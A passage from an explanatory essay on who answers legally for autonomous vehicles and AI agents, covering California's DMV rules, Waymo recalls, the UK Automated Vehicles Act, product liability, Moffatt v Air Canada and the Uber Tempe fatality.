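Step 3 is the weak point because the company under suspicion delivers the evidence. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, notes that police do not have to send the DMV a copy of the notice and have no clear way to confirm that it arrived. Having police send an electronic copy directly to the DMV would solve this cheaply. The briefing also warns that the rules specify no penalties and leave it unclear what the DMV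 will do with a notice. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, had asked the state to make notices as easy for officers to issue as tickets, and to ensure that the DMV also received reports of violations recorded by cameras.

### From two penalties to many

The DMV's new powers over permits may matter more than the notices. Under its 2018 rules, it could only suspend or revoke a company's permit, and it seldom did. In August 2023, Cruise robotaxis blocked emergency crews, and one collided with a fire engine. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV did not want to shut the service down, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. That October, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her 20 feet. After claims that Cruise had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging, the DMV withdrew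 the company's driverless permit and never restored it.

The DMV can now also limit how many cars a company runs, where, at what hours and in what weather, or require a human on board. In November 2026 it used this power to ban Waymo's autonomous cars from state freeways (Kelety, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 17 November 2026). Three Waymos had driven into an active construction zone, and a day later another briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. The DMV's stated reason was "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

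Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. It had been driving on them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Waymo's recall documents list eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. Even at $500 each, fines for all eleven would have totaled $5,500. Losing every freeway trip in the state is a much stronger reason to fix the problem than those fines would be.

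Texas has the opposite combination. Every violation can lead to a ticket, but the state can restrict or suspend an authorization on safety grounds only if the vehicle is unsafe and has caused, or is likely to cause, serious injury. The company also gets a chance to fix the fault first. Repeated illegal U-turns on empty streets might never meet that test.

Under a new rule, California will also fine a company whose robotaxi blocks first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). A fine suits this problem better than it suits a bad turn, because the company can reduce the delay by paying more people to answer the phone and move cars. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get vehicles moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes.

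### A company named in advance

California's police had a problem at the roadside because nobody had agreed beforehand to answer for the driving. *Model State Automated Driving Law* (Smith, 2017), drafted by an American law professor for states to adopt, solves this by requiring an automated vehicle to have an "automated driving provider" before it can be registered. The provider must promise the public that the vehicle is reasonably safe and declare that "clear and convincing evidence" supports its belief. The provider could be the manufacturer or another company that volunteers.

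Smith uses both fictions described at the start. The ADS is the vehicle's only driver, and the provider is liable for rule violations as "a driver or operator" would be. The provider must take reasonable steps to ensure *reasonable* compliance with traffic law, so a car could cross a solid line to pass a broken-down van. The provider must also carry insurance that pays for injuries regardless of fault, and it faces fines of up to $1,000 a day for each violation of the Act.

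The draft also deals with a problem like Tina Bennis's, in which an owner loses a car because of something she could not control. If the state cancels a vehicle's registration because its software is unsafe, the owner is left with a car that nobody can use. Smith would make the provider set aside at least $10,000 per vehicle to compensate her, unless the provider owns the vehicle. This protects the owner and makes it easier for a regulator to take the cars off the road.

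The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 follows a similar plan. Before a vehicle can legally drive itself, a company must become its "authorised self-driving entity" and take responsibility for how the vehicle drives. The company must be of good repute and have enough money to meet its obligations. Ministers must set safety principles that aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". If a vehicle commits traffic infractions, the regulator can fine the company, suspend its authorisation, or order it to correct the problem or compensate those affected. A person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself, but must take over when the car properly signals them to. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

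| Law | Who answers for a traffic violation | Usual consequence | Can they change the software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | The ADS | The section names none | No |
| Texas | The vehicle's owner or authorised company | A citation | Often, if it is a company; a private owner cannot |
| California | The manufacturer | A notice to the DMV, and possible limits on its permit | Yes |
| Smith's model law | The automated driving provider | The same liability as a driver | Yes, if it made the system; otherwise it can withdraw its promise |
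| UK Act | The authorised self-driving entity | Orders to correct the fault, fines, loss of authorisation | Yes |

Naming a company as the responsible party works only while the company exists. If Cruise had sold its cars to the public, their owners would have needed someone to update the software after General Motors stopped paying for the service. A financial check at the beginning helps, but a start-up may close within the fifteen years that a car can last.

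### Correcting every car at once

American drivers must normally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended, because children may be crossing. Between the start of the school year and 20 November 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo's self-driving cars driving past such buses 19 times. Waymo finished updating the software across its fleet on 17 November, but the district kept recording violations. In December the company formally recalled 3,067 vehicles over the software it had already replaced. The violations continued, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, opened an inquiry.

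A company can update the software in 3,067 cars in a few days, but no police force could retrain that many human drivers so quickly. If the new software had worked, every car would have begun stopping for school buses right away, including cars that had never encountered one. But a company can distribute an inadequate correction just as quickly, which leaves the fault in every car.

A police official from the district said that about 98 per cent of people who get one ticket for passing a school bus never get another, but that Waymo did not seem to learn. The comparison is a little unfair, because a fleet meets stopped buses all day, while one commuter might meet one a few times a month. Suppose the fleet meets 1,000 stopped buses a week and passes four. An update that halved the error rate would be a real improvement, but the district would still see two violations a week. To calculate the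 error rate, the regulator needs to know how many stopped buses the cars met, and probably only Waymo has that figure.

The district also asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were picking up and dropping off children. Waymo refused. A year later, it accepted a similar limit. To deal with closed freeway lanes, it took its cars off freeways until it trusted them to drive there. Such a restriction is crude and prevents useful trips, but it works even if engineers do not yet understand the fault.

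Waymo's recalls over closed lanes also show that a recall can leave a problem unsolved. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in June 2026 after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites. In November, Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles for entering closed lanes, and on the same day it issued another recall because its cars did not always stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to. Rivers reports that Waymo had fixed one of the two November faults before filing the papers and was still working on the other.

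These failures can occur despite a good overall record. Waymo says its cars are involved in 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. A regulator who looked only at the recalls might therefore keep safer cars off the road, but ignoring the recalls would leave road workers exposed to an unusual danger. The regulator can take both the recalls and the overall record into account by restricting the cars only on freeways or during school hours.

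### Can an employer answer for a wrong that nobody committed?

If a courier for a parcel company carelessly knocks down a cyclist, the company must compensate her even if it chose, trained and supervised the courier perfectly. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. It helps the cyclist because she doesn't have to show any fault in how the company is run.

Now suppose a delivery robot knocks her down in the same way. O'Keefe raised the difficulty that, under employer liability, a robot with no duty of care has committed no wrong for the company to answer for. The company could therefore reduce its liability by replacing a careful human courier with a robot.

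An employer can be liable for an employee's negligence even when the employee cannot be sued. In the English case *Broom v Morgan* (1953), a husband and wife worked at the same public house, and she fell through a trapdoor he had left open. A wife could not then sue her husband for negligence, but the Court of Appeal held their employer liable because the husband's immunity protected only him. The same reasoning does not cover a robot, because the husband had broken a duty of care he owed his wife, and a robot owes no such duty.

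O'Keefe's solution is to give the AI agent a duty of its own, so that its breach can be attributed to the company. The agent needs no money, since the company pays. Utah may have partly done this by making the automated driving system "responsible" for lawful driving. But that provision applies only "for the purpose of assessing compliance" with traffic and motor vehicle laws, and a court that reasoned as the UK Supreme Court did in *Fowler* might refuse to extend it to a claim for damages.

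A legislature could get the same result in one sentence, by making a company liable whenever it would have been liable for a human employee who did the same thing. This is the Fictive Approach again, and it would usually work for a delivery robot on a pavement. Both solutions have trouble with mistakes that no person would make. A robot might have far fewer accidents than human couriers but occasionally mistake a cyclist in a patterned coat for a hedge. Its makers would want the court to judge it on its overall record, but a human courier's employer could not defend one careless turn by pointing to ten years of good riding, and there is little reason to treat the company using the robot more leniently.

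The cyclist could instead sue the company for its own negligence. She would have to show that it chose a bad robot, skipped a test or ignored earlier accidents. Her case would then be about the human decisions that the deodand juries had no proper way to punish. But it would be expensive, because the company holds most of the evidence, and it would fail if the company had been careful.

Product liability is the other main route. Here the question is whether the robot was defective, and in many legal systems the manufacturer can be liable without having been careless. The European Union's new product liability directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, makes several changes that matter for AI:

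- Software counts as a product, whether it comes in a machine or on its own.
- A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after sale.
- The manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply a safety update that was within its control.
- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If a case is still excessively difficult to prove because of its technical complexity, the court can presume a defect or its causal link to the harm, provided that the claimant shows it to be likely.

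These changes would help the cyclist a great deal. However, the directive compensates individuals only for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, not for purely financial loss, so a shopper whose agent books the wrong flight would need some other claim. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to ease claims based on fault in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

| Claim against the company or maker | What the cyclist must show | Main difficulty |
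|---|---|---|
| Vicarious liability, with a duty on the robot | The robot broke its duty while doing the company's work | The law must first create the duty |
| Liability as if for a human employee | A human who did the same would have been careless | Some of the robot's mistakes have no human equivalent |
| The company's own negligence | The company chose, tested or supervised the robot badly | The company may have been careful |
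| Product liability | The robot was defective and the defect hurt her | Some losses do not count, and proof may need experts |

For physical injuries, product liability is probably enough if claimants get help with evidence, and it avoids the question of what duties a robot owes. The case for some form of vicarious liability is stronger for agents that do office work, since their mistakes mostly cost people money.

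### The chatbot that spoke for itself

Some companies have tried to use the AI's independence as a defence. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The chatbot also linked to another page on the site, which gave the airline's real policy and did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused his claim.

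In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims online, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this argument "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one page more than another. It also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and so owed him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

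The tribunal treated the chatbot's words as Air Canada's own and asked whether the airline had been careful, so it did not need vicarious liability. That reasoning suits a chatbot that only repeats a company's policies. It would be harder to apply if an agent had negotiated with Moffatt for an hour and offered him terms that nobody at the airline had considered, even though he would have just as much reason to rely on them.

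California's legislature rejected a similar defence in advance. AB 316 added the Civil Code section that LASST cites against OpenAI, and that section rules out the defence that an AI acted autonomously. Defendants can still argue that their AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that someone else was partly to blame. An injured person must also still prove a claim, and AB 316 does not supply the missing breach of duty.

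### Blaming the nearest human

A company can also escape blame when the blame falls on the person closest to the machine. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel to take over if anything went wrong. The NTSB found that she had been looking at her phone.

It also found several failures at Uber. The driving system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, because its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. It had also cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one and supervised these operators poorly, although people are known to lose concentration when they watch a machine that usually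 works.

Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide the following year, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

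Vasquez was partly to blame, since watching the road was her job and the NTSB named her inattention as the immediate cause. But she had no say in how the software classified pedestrians or how many people sat in the car, and punishing her did nothing to correct those decisions.

Some statutes still require a human operator. Vermont Statutes' *Automated Vehicle Testing* permits automated vehicles only for testing and defines the operator as a trained and licensed person. The operator must sit behind the wheel, monitor the vehicle and be able to take control immediately. This is reasonable for a prototype, as long as courts don't excuse the company because an operator was present. The law also requires the company to train its operators and carry $5 million of insurance.

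The human most closely involved in an AI's actions may soon be in another country. California now regulates remote assistants, who advise a vehicle that cannot determine how to proceed, and remote drivers, who steer it from elsewhere. Both need a driving licence, but the California State Assembly notes that a foreign one is enough, so they can work abroad. Taxi drivers in California may drive for no more than 12 hours in 24 before a long break, but remote drivers of robotaxis have no such limit. If a remote driver makes a fatal mistake in the fourteenth hour of a shift, a prosecutor will find it easier to identify the tired driver than the person who scheduled the shift.

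### When someone dies

A company can receive a traffic notice because nobody has to prove what the driver was thinking. For homicide, however, Mixon explains that California law requires a particular defendant to have had a guilty state of mind, above the level of criminal negligence. Even criminal negligence requires a person who was negligent. A notice to the manufacturer establishes neither, and earlier cases show how hard it is to find a guilty state of mind in a large company.

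Prosecutors can often still charge a person. Mixon describes a Texas case from June 2026, in which a Tesla ran off a road in Harris County and killed a woman in her own house. According to an arrest affidavit, the car was going 73 miles an hour in a residential area and the driver was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the self-driving system. He faces a manslaughter charge. Investigators also found that he had searched online a month earlier for whether the system was aggressive enough. Tesla sells its software with driving profiles that range from "Sloth" to "Mad Max". A prosecutor may one day use a driver's choice of profile as evidence of recklessness, but in an empty robotaxi the company chooses the profile.

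Leaving the gap alone is defensible. A court that convicts someone of homicide declares them gravely to blame, which would be false if a careful company's software made a rare mistake. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, and engineers who feared prison over every fatal error might delay self-driving cars that would reduce that number. Even without a prosecution, the family can sue and the regulator can take the cars off the road.

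The opposing argument is that some deaths result from gross carelessness that no single person committed. A company might learn that its cars fail to recognise people in wheelchairs, pass the warning between four departments and keep the cars running. A human driver who took an equivalent risk could go to prison, whereas the company would pay damages, perhaps in a private settlement that keeps the facts from the public. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death.

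The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 fits this situation better than murder or ordinary manslaughter. Under this British law, a company is guilty if the way it organises its activities causes a death through a gross breach of its duty of care, and its senior management played a substantial part in that breach. The Act removes the need to find one guilty director, which was the obstacle to convicting the company after the *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank. The court can impose an unlimited fine and order the company to publicise its conviction. The Automated Vehicles Act adds offences for companies that give regulators false safety information or withhold it, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result.

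Neither Act requires anyone to pretend that the software had a guilty mind. Under both, nobody is criminally liable for some deaths, including those caused by an error that a careful company could not have found. For those deaths, a legislature could still require a public investigation like the NTSB's, so that the family learns what happened even if nobody is to blame.
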